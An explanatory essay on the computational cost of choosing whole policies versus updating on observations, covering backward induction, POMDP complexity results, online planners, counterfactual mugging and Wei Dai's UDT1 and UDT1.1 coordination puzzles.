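# The computational cost of choosing whole policies, and when updating can stand in for it

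## What it means to choose a policy instead of an act

In decision theory, a *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every history an agent might encounter. A *history* is the sequence of the agent's observations and acts up to some moment. If the agent randomises, the policy assigns probabilities to the possible acts instead. Game theorists call a policy a *strategy*.

People usually wait to see what happens and then work out what is best, without settling what they would have done otherwise. The statistician Leonard Savage described this habit with the proverb "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", and choosing a whole policy at the start with "look before you leap". Choosing a whole policy seems safer, since an agent that has compared all its plans cannot have missed a better one. But even a problem that fits on half a page can have too many policies to compare in practice.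 Quite often, a procedure that takes less computation leads to the same policy, so the full comparison is unnecessary.

### Counting policies

Suppose the owner of a painting has three weeks to sell it. In the first week, a dealer offers $60. In each of the next two weeks, the owner gets a new offer, which is equally likely to be $100 or $40. Each week the owner either accepts the offer, which completes the sale, or declines it, and a declined offer lapses. If the painting is still unsold after the third week, it is worth nothing.

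A decision tree for this problem has one decision point for each situation in which the owner might have to choose. Week one has a single point, week two has two (one for each possible offer), and week three has four, which makes seven. In general, an agent that makes n decisions, with one of two observations arriving between each decision and the next, faces 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 decision points. A policy picks one of two acts at every point, so the number of policies is 2 raised to the power 2^n − 1. (The count runs over observations alone, because an agent that knows its own policy can work out from the observations what it must have done earlier.)

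| Decisions | Decision points | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10^308 |

A computer that scored a billion billion policies every second would need something like 10^290 seconds to get through the last row.

Some of these policies differ only at points the owner will never reach. A policy that accepts the first $60, for example, still has an entry for each of the six later points. Merging policies that always lead to the same actions cuts the painting owner's 128 policies to 26. With ten weeks to sell, merging still leaves about 10^181, which is too many to enumerate.

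### Working backwards

Working backward from the last week identifies the owner's best policy without comparing all 128. In week three, the owner should accept any offer, because any money is better than none, so the four final points are worth $100, $40, $100 and $40. In week two, declining leads to an even chance of $100 or $40, worth $70 on average, so the owner should accept an offer of $100 and decline an offer of $40. The two week-two points are therefore worth $100 and $70. In week one, declining is worth the average of those two figures, $85, which is more than the $60 offered. The best policy is to decline the first offer, accept only $100 in week two, and accept anything in week three.

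This procedure is *backward induction*. It visited each of the seven points once. With ten decisions, it would visit 1,023 points and find the best of about 10^308 policies while examining almost none of them individually. If the agent continues after either act, and earlier acts change later prospects, the tree has to branch on acts as well as observations, and ten decisions produce 349,525 points. A laptop can still process that many in a moment, so a vast number of policies does not by itself make a problem hard.

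The shortcut works because the owner can decide what to do at each point without knowing what the policy does in other parts of the tree. Deciding one final-week point eliminates 64 of the 128 policies, deciding a second eliminates half of the remaining 64, and after seven such decisions one policy is left.

Backward induction does have a limit of its own, since the tree also grows exponentially, only much more slowly than the list of policies. A hundred decisions make about 10^30 points. Here an agent that decides as it goes along has a further advantage. Each observation removes half of the tree that lay ahead, and the agent never has to work out what it would have done in the half that did not happen. (Its first decision still calls for some looking ahead, so the saving is smaller than it may seem.)

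### When branch-by-branch choice loses nothing

A single decision is enough to show exactly when this is safe. Write x for the observation, y for the act, f(x, y) for the resulting utility, and E for the average over observations, weighted by their probabilities. A policy for one decision is a lookup table g, with one entry g(x) for each observation. Then:

max over y of E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max over y of f(x, y)] = max over g of E[f(x, g(x))]

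The left expression is the best the agent can do with one fixed act, chosen before seeing x. The middle expression is the best it can do by seeing x first and then picking an act. The right expression is the best it can do by picking a lookup table in advance. In the painting owner's second week, accepting every offer is worth $70 on average, and so is declining every offer. Choosing after seeing the offer is worth $85, the average of $100 and $70. The best table, "accept $100, decline $40", is also worth $85.

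A fixed act can never beat the best table because it is itself a table with the same entry on every line. The equality holds because the expected utility of a table is a sum with one term per observation, p(x) × f(x, g(x)), where p(x) is the probability of x. The entry g(x) appears only in the term for x, so maximizing each term separately maximizes the sum. An agent can therefore wait until it has made its observation and choose only the entry for that observation.

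All of this assumes that the probabilities p(x) do not change when g changes. If the chance of meeting one observation depends on the table's entry for another, that entry affects several terms of the sum, and filling in the table line by line can produce a bad table. The assumption holds in the example, because the dealers make their offers without regard to what the owner plans to do, and it holds in most ordinary problems. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, a short encyclopaedia entry, makes nearly the same distinction: choosing by policy and choosing after updating agree when the payoff depends only on how the agent behaves given the inputs it actually got, and may differ when the payoff also depends on how it would have behaved given other inputs. A world where the payoff depends on both is called a *policy-dependent environment*.

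### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In a common version, an honest being who can reliably predict people's behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, the being pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The agent learns of the game after the coin has landed heads, and must decide whether to pay.

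Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. (Nesov's original has the coin faces the other way round and a prize of $10,000, so that paying is worth $4,950 in advance.)

The assumption about probabilities fails here because the probabilities of the agent's observations depend on its policy, even though the coin is fair whatever the agent intends. The agent can observe a demand for $100, a gift of $1,000, or no gift. These have probabilities ½, ½ and 0 under the paying policy, and ½, 0 and ½ under the refusing policy. The table's entry for "demand" therefore changes the probabilities of the other two observations, and an agent that chooses that entry by itself, comparing −$100 with $0, ignores this effect.

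*Updateful choice* means choosing the act that is best given what the agent has observed, ignoring branches that the observation rules out. An updateful agent refuses to pay. *Updateless choice* means following an *ex ante optimal* policy, which is one with the highest expected utility under the probabilities the agent held before any observation. An updateless agent pays. It knows that heads came up and uses that knowledge to find the right line of its table, but not to reweigh the branches. Other agents fall in between, updating on some kinds of information and not on others.

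An updateful agent that learned of the game before the toss would also choose to pay, and would bind itself to do so, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused. Nesov rules this out by having the agent learn of the game too late to commit. He also stipulates that the agent and the other player will never meet again, so the agent has no reputation to protect. The two kinds of agent therefore disagree only about what to do when they never had a chance to commit.

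The best policy ex ante depends on everything the agent thought might happen, including games it turns out not to be playing, so updateless choice doesn't always mean paying whoever asks. One reader replied to Nesov's post with a second predictor, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the original demand. If an agent expects to meet this predictor with probability p and Nesov's otherwise, paying is the better policy only if $4,950 × (1 − p) exceeds $10,000 × p, which requires p to be below about 0.33.

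In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a case in which an agent's policy affects the probability of the observation it is responding to. A researcher has the source code of a program that trades on the stock market, and can use it to predict what the program will do. The researcher could release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million, but is very risk-averse and will release it only when quite sure of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, but a program with a policy of refusing never faces the virus. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that wherever the two methods differ, agents that select policies outperform agents that condition on their observations, because a policy-selecting agent can always imitate a conditioning agent, but not vice versa. They score both agents from the standpoint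 before the observation, and the two sides dispute whether that is the right standpoint.

### Information sets and perfect recall

The painting owner always knew which offer had arrived. Suppose the owner is now travelling, and a messenger reports only that some offer has arrived. The owner can no longer tell the two decision points of week two apart. Game theorists call a group of situations that the agent cannot tell apart an *information set*, and the agent must act the same way in all of them. A policy has one entry per information set, so if the messenger also leaves out which offer it is in week three, the owner has three information sets and only eight policies. The owner is also worse off, because the week-two choice is now worth $70, the value of the best fixed act, down from $85.

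An agent in an information set has to consider all the decision points in the set together, weighting each by how likely it is. These weights do not depend on the agent's own plan if the agent has *perfect recall*, meaning that it never forgets what it has observed or done. Every point in the set then shares the same record of the agent's past observations and acts, so the agent's own choices affect the probability of reaching each point by the same factor, which cancels out of the relative odds. In an ordinary problem, where nothing reacts to the agent's plans, such an agent can update on what it has seen and work backwards through its own histories much as before.

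An agent that forgets may lose this guarantee. One information set can then contain points that the agent reached by different acts of its own, and changing the policy changes how likely the agent is to be at each point. The best act given what the agent knows is therefore not defined until the agent has fixed the policy it was trying to choose. Some forgetting is harmless. For example, an owner who has forgotten last week's offer by week three loses nothing, because a lapsed offer has no bearing on whether to take the new one.

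### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the required time or memory grows with the length n of the problem's description. A problem is *intractable* if the time grows faster than any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The same method can be fast or slow depending on the form of the description. Backward induction is fast relative to the length of a tree with every point written out. But a few lines of rules can describe a tree with 10^30 points, and backward induction is very slow relative to the length of those rules. These measures describe the worst case, so an intractable problem may have many easy instances.

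Four classes of problem matter here. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, but nobody knows a search much faster than trying every group. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP is a scaled-up NP, in which both the evidence and the time to check it may be exponential. A policy written out in full, with an entry for every history, can be evidence of that size. Each class contains the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that NEXP includes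 problems outside NP, and therefore outside P, so a problem at least as hard as everything in NEXP has no polynomial-time algorithm. The corresponding claims for NP and PSPACE are believed but unproven. Fortnow shares the belief, expects no proof in his lifetime, and notes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the recent proof of an algebraic analogue supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. Such beliefs can be wrong, as the exponential-time hypothesis was. It is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP about one standard problem in logic, and researchers had derived many hardness results from it since 1999. Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI proved it false in October 2026, though P ≠ NP remains open.

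## One agent with a noisy sensor

Unlike the painting owner, who saw every offer exactly, many agents have only unreliable evidence about what determines their payoffs. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) starts with a robot that has a map of an office building but sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner or overshoots a turn. The standard model of such problems is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It consists of a set of hidden states, a set of acts, the probability of each next state given the present state and act, a reward for each act in each state, and the probability of each observation given the act and the state it leads to. The agent knows all of this but does not know which state it is in.

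### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the model with a problem small enough to work by hand. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Each arrangement is equally likely. Opening the door with the reward scores 10, and opening the door with the tiger scores −100. The agent can also listen, which scores −1 and lets it hear a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the game resets with the tiger behind a random door.

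Opening a door without listening has an expected reward of ½ × 10 − ½ × 100 = −45. After one growl from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, so opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. That is still worse than listening again, which has a reward of −1. If the second growl also comes from the left, the agent compares the chance of two correct growls, 0.85² = 0.7225, with the chance of two wrong ones, 0.15² = 0.0225. The tiger is then on the left with probability 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97, and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door rises to about 6.7. If the second growl comes from the right, the two growls cancel out and the probability returns to 0.5.

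| Lead of one side, in growls | Probability that the tiger is there | Value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

If the agent has three decisions to make, there are seven decision points with three acts at each, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 policies. The best one, found by working backwards, is to listen twice, open a door if the growls agree, and otherwise listen again. Its expected value is −2 + 0.745 × 6.7 − 0.255 × 1, or about 2.7.

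An updateful agent arrives at the same policy. After two growls from the left, it compares 6.7 for opening the right-hand door with −1 for listening. An agent choosing a whole policy in advance compares 2.49 with −0.37. These are the same two figures multiplied by 0.3725, the probability of hearing two growls from the left, so their order doesn't change.

### The belief state

The table needs only the lead, and not the order in which the growls came. Ten rounds of listening can produce 1,024 different histories but only 11 different probabilities for the tiger's position. The agent's probability distribution over hidden states, given its history, is its *belief state*. Write b(s) for the probability of state s before the agent acts. After act a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is, by Bayes' rule,

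b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

where T gives the probabilities of the next state, O gives the probabilities of the observation, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The agent can compute this from the old belief, the last act and the last observation, and can then throw the rest of its history away. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief state a *sufficient statistic*: nothing further about the past would help the agent predict the present state, so nothing further would raise its expected reward.

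It follows that the agent can plan over beliefs instead of histories. Let V(b, t) be the best expected total reward from belief b with t decisions left, and r(b, a) the expected immediate reward of act a. Then:

V(b, t) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) × V(b′, t − 1) ]

This is backward induction again. Neither formula has a term for what the agent would have done after a different observation, because nothing in a POMDP reacts to the agent's policy itself. An agent that remembers its past, updates by the first formula and chooses by the second therefore follows an ex ante optimal policy.

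But the second formula has V on both sides, so the best act depends on how the agent will act later as well as on its belief. With two decisions left in the tiger problem, an agent that is 97% sure of the tiger's position should still listen. If it opens a door now, the game resets and its best last act is to listen, for a total of about 5.7. Listening first, then opening a door only if the new growl agrees with the earlier ones, is worth about 6.6.

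### Why the problem stays hard after updating

If the agent could see the state, planning would take polynomial time, since a policy would need only one act for each state and time. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that hiding the state makes the problem *PSPACE-complete* when the number of decisions is no larger than the size of the problem's description. This means that the problem belongs to PSPACE and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. It belongs to PSPACE because a computer can explore the tree one branch at a time, reusing the same memory for each.

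The hardness proof encodes a logic game as a POMDP. The game has a list of clauses, such as "x is true or y is false". The player and chance take turns setting the variables, and the player wins if every clause comes out true. Deciding whether the player has a strategy that always wins is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. In the POMDP, the hidden state includes one clause, drawn at random at the start. The agent sets the player's variables and observes how chance sets the others. At the end, it loses 1 if the hidden clause is false. The agent never learns which clause was drawn, so it can rule out a loss only by making every clause true, whatever chance does. The best policy is therefore worth 0 if the player has a strategy that always wins, and less than 0 otherwise.

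The clauses "x or y" and "not x or not y" together require exactly one of the variables to be true. If chance sets y first, the agent sets x to the opposite and never loses. If the agent has to set x first, chance makes one clause false half the time. The false clause is the secret one in half of those cases, so the best policy is worth −¼.

Updating is trivial in this game because no observation gives evidence about which clause the world picked. The agent's belief is a uniform distribution over the clauses, plus a record of which ones are already true. Choosing the first value is hard because it requires knowing whether the agent can still win the rest of the game. No branches have been ruled out at that point, so the agent still has to solve the whole problem.

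Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that even if the agent could do unlimited computation beforehand, it most likely could not follow an optimal policy using polynomial time and memory during the run. If every such game had an optimal policy with a short description, a computer could settle any PSPACE question by guessing the description and checking that no sequence of chance moves defeats it. Few complexity theorists believe that all PSPACE questions can be settled this way. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) extended the result to approximately optimal policies, under a similar assumption about complexity classes.

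An agent might therefore settle for the best policy that has a short description. Mundhenk (2000), in *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, found that finding such a policy is complete for a class called NP^PP, which lies between NP and PSPACE. PP contains questions of the form "does a fast randomised program answer yes in more than half of its possible runs?" Calculating the value of a given small policy is already complete for PP, because there are too many possible runs to add up one by one. Finding the best small policy also requires a search through the candidates.

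### Approximate answers and endless problems

The logic game leaves open whether a nearly optimal policy is easy to find, because a bad strategy might fail on only one clause, for only one sequence of chance's moves, and so lose very little in expectation. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extended the hardness result to nearly optimal policies. They used a theorem that turns any PSPACE question into a game that the player can win either almost always or almost never. In their POMDP, the agent plays this game and then has to repeat its settings while the process checks every clause. The process keeps a hidden record of one variable, so an agent that changes its answers sometimes gets caught and forfeits all later rewards. Over many rounds, the agent gains nothing by changing its answers, and the best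 achievable reward is far higher when the answer to the original question is yes.

Unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the best achievable reward to within even 99% of its true value. Lusena and colleagues note that fast methods may still come close on many problems, but nobody can guarantee that they will do so on all of them.

The problem becomes undecidable when there is no last decision. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every POMDP that runs forever, whether some policy is worth more than a given amount. The proof for average reward turns a computer program into a POMDP in which some policy scores close to 1 if the program halts, and every policy scores close to 0 if it does not. Deciding between these cases would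 mean deciding whether the program halts, which no algorithm can do for every program. Because the two scores are so far apart, no algorithm can approximate the best average reward either.

Discounting makes this problem much less serious. If each step's reward counts 5% less than the one before, rewards after step 200 carry less than 0.004% of the total weight, and a long enough finite plan can come arbitrarily close to the optimum. The exact threshold question remains undecidable, but a practical agent seems unlikely to need the answer.

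### Better sensors

Golowich and colleagues noticed that in the simplest of the 1987 hardness proofs, the agent gets no observations about the hidden state at all. They asked what happens if every observation is at least somewhat informative. Their condition, *γ-observability*, compares any two beliefs b and b′ with the probabilities of observations that they imply:

‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

Here O turns a belief about states into a forecast of observations, and the double bars denote the sum of absolute differences. If two agents' beliefs about the state differ by some amount, their forecasts of the next observation must differ by at least γ times that amount. Listening for the tiger gives γ = 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, and γ would be 0 if the tiger were silent. The condition does not restrict how the hidden state changes. This is an advantage because a designer can often fit a better sensor but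 can rarely change the world's dynamics.

Under this condition, two agents that start with different beliefs and receive the same observations come to agree exponentially fast, on average. An agent can then plan as if only a short window of recent acts and observations mattered, using a table with one entry per window instead of one per history. The algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows roughly like n^(log n). For n = 1,000 that is about 10³⁰, against 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. The algorithm is still intractable by the strict definition, and the exponent includes a factor of 1/γ⁴, which is about 4 for the tiger's sensor but about 123 if listening is only 65% reliable. The result is important for theory, but the algorithm is impractical.

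In November 2026, Dobson, Jog and Shiu weakened the condition in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. They call a sensor *ρ-decodable* if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state. With ρ = ½, the chance that ten guesses in a row are all wrong is typically about one in a thousand. The agent does not know which guesses were right, but it can keep a probability distribution over when it last guessed correctly, and it needs only the acts and observations since then. Planning over these summaries also takes quasi-polynomial time, even where old observations stay relevant for a long time.

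Decodability has the practical merit that a computer can find the best ρ for a given sensor in polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard. It also covers an older case. Burago, De Rougemont and Slissenko (1996), in *On the complexity of partially observed Markov decision processes*, had shown that near-optimal planning takes polynomial time if only a few hidden states can produce any given observation, although exact planning remains NP-hard. If at most m states fit each observation, guessing among them at random gives ρ = 1/m. (By the same reasoning, a blind guess between two doors is right half the time, so the condition demands something of the sensor only when there are many states.)

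It is unclear how much further this can go. Golowich and colleagues proved that, if the exponential-time hypothesis holds, no algorithm can do substantially better than theirs, and Dobson and colleagues extended the same bound to decodable problems. Neither bound unconditionally rules out polynomial-time planning with informative sensors. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) proves that some of the easy classes stay easy when agents do not know which of several POMDPs they are in.

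### Policies with little memory

The optimal policy is sometimes very small. For the endless, discounted tiger problem, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the agent should keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. This takes only five memory states: the counts are level, the left is ahead by one or two, or the right is ahead by one or two. A policy in this form is called a *finite-state controller*, and an agent that has one no longer needs to calculate probabilities.

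No formula gives the size of the controller in advance. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs to hear five more growls from one side than the other before opening a door, which requires a larger controller. At a lead of four, opening a door is worth about 1.5, but listening further is worth more. Some problems that run forever have no optimal controller of any finite size.

The smallest controllers are *memoryless* policies, which respond only to the latest observation. In the tiger problem with three decisions, an agent that remembers only the last growl it heard is never more than 85% confident of where the tiger is. It can do no better than listen three times and lose 3, whereas the best policy gains about 2.7. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, and Lusena and colleagues showed that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even find one that is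 at least as good as the average memoryless policy.

This difficulty, unlike the one in the logic game, arises because a memoryless agent lacks perfect recall and its early actions affect which hidden states are likely to lie behind a later observation. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) presents a method that improves the policy for one time step, recomputes the affected probabilities, and moves to the neighbouring step, sweeping forwards and then backwards. Each change leaves the policy at least as good as before. The procedure stops at a locally optimal policy, one that no change at a single time step can improve, though changes at several steps together might. That may be good enough for many purposes. van Zuijlen and Antunes cite an earlier method by Cohen and Parmentier whose memoryless policies came within 20% of the full optimum on 60%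 of a large set of test problems.

### Planning from the current belief

Exact methods are practical only for small problems. In 1998, Kaelbling and colleagues reported that theirs became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. Most methods for larger problems plan *online* instead of computing a whole policy in advance. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) describes a procedure in which the agent builds a tree of possible acts and observations from its current belief, executes only the first act of the best plan it finds, updates its belief, and repeats the process.

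As with the painting owner's offers, each observation removes part of the tree ahead. The agent then faces a POMDP that starts from its current belief and has one decision fewer, so a problem with a hundred decisions still has 99 after the first observation. Solving it still means choosing a policy, with an act for every observation that may yet arrive.

Online planners therefore sample the future instead of enumerating it. A widely used one is POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010 and *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) sets out step by step. It represents the belief by a collection of *particles*, each a guess at the hidden state. For each simulated run, it draws one particle at random and follows the tree downwards, choosing at each history h the act a with the highest value of

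V(ha) + c √(log N(h) / N(ha))

where V(ha) is the average result of that act so far, N counts visits, and c is a constant. The second term is large for acts that the search has rarely tried, so promising acts get most of the runs without the others being forgotten. When a run leaves the known part of the tree, the planner adds a new node, plays on by some simple rule, and uses the total reward to revise the averages along the path. The number of runs depends on how much time there is, and not on the number of histories.

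POMCP handles distant rewards poorly. *POrTAL* (2025) points out that if rewards come only after a long series of correct acts, few simulated runs will reach any. The averages near the root then contain almost no information about which act is better. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) adds that planners of this type search only as well as the rules they use to finish a run. BetaZero, a planner from 2024, instead trains neural networks to guide the search. But its networks receive only the mean and standard deviation of the particles' features, which can leave out the detail the decision depends on.

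## Two copies given different numbers

In the tiger problem, the agent could wait for the growls before choosing, because its reward didn't depend on what it would have done after different growls. Waiting no longer works when two copies of an agent act at the same time, see different things, and share a payoff that depends on both acts. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed the first updateless decision theory, found that his theory could fail in such a case because the agent, even though it doesn't update, chooses one act at a time instead of a whole policy.

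### Choosing one output

Dai set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent is a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is another program that runs S at certain points and uses what S returns. Each copy of the agent is another point where the world runs S. The agent picks the output with the best expected consequences across all the worlds it cares about, including those its input rules out.

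Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, written as a world program that runs S on heads and consults a predictor of S on tails. If the predictor is reliable, the agent pays. It doesn't have to compare long policies, because it has to decide how to respond to only one input, the demand for money.

In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one by one from an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability of red and is scored on accuracy. It could face 671 different histories, so even with only ten possible answers to each, there would be 10^671 functions from histories to answers. Dai mentions that the agent could generate functions at random and keep a good one, but with so many that would be hopeless. It can instead deduce the rule "red balls left, divided by balls left", which gives the same answers as ordinary updating. Updating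 works here because each prediction is scored separately and doesn't affect which ball comes next.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement of this theory, which Dai now calls UDT1. For an input X and a possible output Y, the agent computes

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

and returns the output with the highest result. E is a complete account of how the world programs might run, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the agent were to return Y on receiving X. Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it works.

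### The numbered copies

In February 2010, Dai published a problem that UDT1 seems to get wrong. A powerful being copies the agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

A policy here is a map from the two possible inputs to the two options. There are four maps:

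| Map | Reply to "1" | Reply to "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | $0 |
| AB | A | B | $10 |
| BA | B | A | $10 |
| BB | B | B | $0 |

AB and BA both win. But UDT1, on receiving the input "1", compares only the outputs A and B, and to do that it needs to know what copy 2 will do in each case. If it expects copy 2 to make the same choice, A and B are both worth $0. If it expects copy 2 to make the opposite choice, both are worth $10. If it thinks copy 2 is equally likely to choose either, both are worth $5. Whichever it assumes, A and B tie, and the agent needs a rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first option in alphabetical order. Copy 2 reasons in the same way, reaches the same tie and applies the same rule. Both copies choose A and get nothing. (Breaking the tie with a coin flip would be better, since the copies would then differ half the time and get $5 each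 on average.)

Dai's solution, UDT1.1, is to set the number aside, choose a whole map, and only then look up the reply to the number. In McAllister's notation, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

for every map f, finds the map f* with the highest result, and returns f*(X). AB and BA still tie, but this tie does no harm. Both copies compare the same four maps and break the tie by the same rule, so both settle on AB. Copy 1 then outputs A and copy 2 outputs B.

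M's task is also easier in UDT1.1. A map specifies what both copies do, so the agent can run the world program and see what happens. A single output doesn't specify copy 2's choice, so M has to predict what S, the program calling it, will output on another input.

UDT1 fails because the payoff depends on both entries of the map together, so the agent can't fill them in one by one as the painting owner could. Updating doesn't cause the failure, since a copy's number carries no information about the payoffs.

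One reader objected that a copy that has already seen "1" can choose only its reply to "1", but the copy's program does the calculation before reading the number, so nothing has to force the copy to ignore it. UDT1.1 does require that reading the number leave the agent's preferences unchanged. Suppose that copy 1 dies if the choices match and copy 2 dies if they differ. Every map kills exactly one copy, so an agent that values both equally is indifferent between all four. It breaks the tie alphabetically and picks AA, which kills copy 1. If copy 1 came to care only about itself on learning its number, it would rather flip a coin than follow AA.

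### The price of a whole map

The number of maps is the number of acts raised to the power of the number of inputs. With 20 numbered copies and two options, UDT1 compares two outputs, while UDT1.1 compares about a million maps. A number from 1 to 20 is a very small input. If the agent's memories and sensory data fill just 20 bits, there are about a million possible inputs, and the number of maps has 315,653 digits. McAllister points out that the agent needs to find f* only once, because the calculation doesn't depend on the input, but this helps little if the agent can't finish the calculation.

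Some large problems of this kind are still easy. If ten copies have to choose ten different options, there are 10 billion maps, of which 3.6 million win, and one of the winning maps is "choose the option with your own number". But backward induction doesn't generally help, because no copy sees what the others have done. There is probably no other general shortcut, since planning for a team that shares a payoff but can't communicate is NEXP-hard. A later proposal, UDT1.01, is therefore an attempt to identify worlds in which an agent can safely choose acts one at a time.

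### Copies as players with a common payoff

Game theorists would treat the copies as separate players who want the same thing. A set of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can do better by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. Dai (2002) had already treated copies this way in a mailing-list message. In his example, two copies of one person choose between two options without knowing which copy they are, and their choices decide which two prizes the person wins. If both choose option 1, the person wins a television and a stereo. If both choose option 2, the person wins two televisions, which is worse. Both choosing option 1 is an equilibrium, but both choosing option 2 may also be one, depending on how much the person values the prizes they would win if the copies chose differently. Dai answered that the copies could agree on the better equilibrium, either beforehand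 or implicitly. UDT1 handles this case without agreement, because both copies receive the same input and so return the same output.

Vladimir Slepnev's *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (2018) claims that when all players in such a game have the same utility function, everyone following the best joint policy is a Nash equilibrium and gives everyone the highest possible expected utility. Slepnev concluded that a player can follow its part of that policy without assuming that the others will do the same. A commenter replied that the argument only justifies making that assumption. If the other players have settled on something else, following the best joint policy may be a mistake. Slepnev agreed. The argument also doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because the players there rank the outcomes differently.

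Abram Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) says that UDT1.1 ensures that an agent "can hunt stag with itself". In a stag hunt, two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it, and a hunter who doubts the other does better to catch a hare alone. Two copies that start from the same prior probabilities will calculate the same best policy and can rely on each other to follow it. Demski sees no good reason to expect this of two unrelated agents, whose policies may be incompatible if they choose them before learning anything about each other.

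Even with a common payoff, an equilibrium may not be the best one available. In a variant adapted from one Slepnev mentions, each copy gets $12 from AB but only $10 from BA. BA is then *locally optimal*, because changing either entry by itself makes the choices match, and the copies get nothing. But only AB is *globally optimal*, meaning that no other map does better. An agent that starts with BA has to change both entries at once to reach AB. Every globally optimal map is also locally optimal, because an improvement to one entry would improve the whole map.

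Checking local optimality takes much less computation. With 20 inputs and two acts, the agent compares its map with 20 others instead of about a million. This makes it attractive to improve a map one entry at a time, as van Zuijlen and Antunes did with memoryless policies, but the agent may reach BA and stop there.

Random changes can get it unstuck, but this may take a very long time. Suppose that matching choices pay $1 instead of nothing, and that the copies play many practice rounds. In each round, one copy, chosen at random, switches to a random option with probability (1/u)^20, where u is the last payoff in dollars. Higher payoffs make switching rarer, and in the long run the copies spend about 97% of their rounds at AB. But if they reach BA, the chance of leaving it is less than one in 10^20 per round.

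### Could UDT1 have coordinated anyway?

Slepnev uses two games to show what UDT1.1 adds. In both, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. In one game, they win $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. If both press button 1, neither can gain by switching alone. Slepnev thinks UDT1 can still find the better answer, because Alice and Bob have the same input. A UDT1 agent can prove that if every instance with this input presses button 2, it will get $200.

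In the other game, an experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the instructions may differ. They win $500 each if both obey, $100 each if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. If the experimenter picks each instruction by a separate coin flip, "obey" is worth $500, "always press 1" and "always press 2" are worth $175 each, and "disobey" is worth nothing. UDT1.1 therefore obeys. But Slepnev argues that a UDT1 agent that relies on proofs gets stuck. If Alice is told to press button 1, she can't easily prove that obeying will earn $500, because the payoff also depends on how Bob responds to what may be a different instruction. Obeying is the only equilibrium in this game, so Slepnev concludes that the point of UDT1.1 is to make more equilibria reachable, not to pick the best of several.

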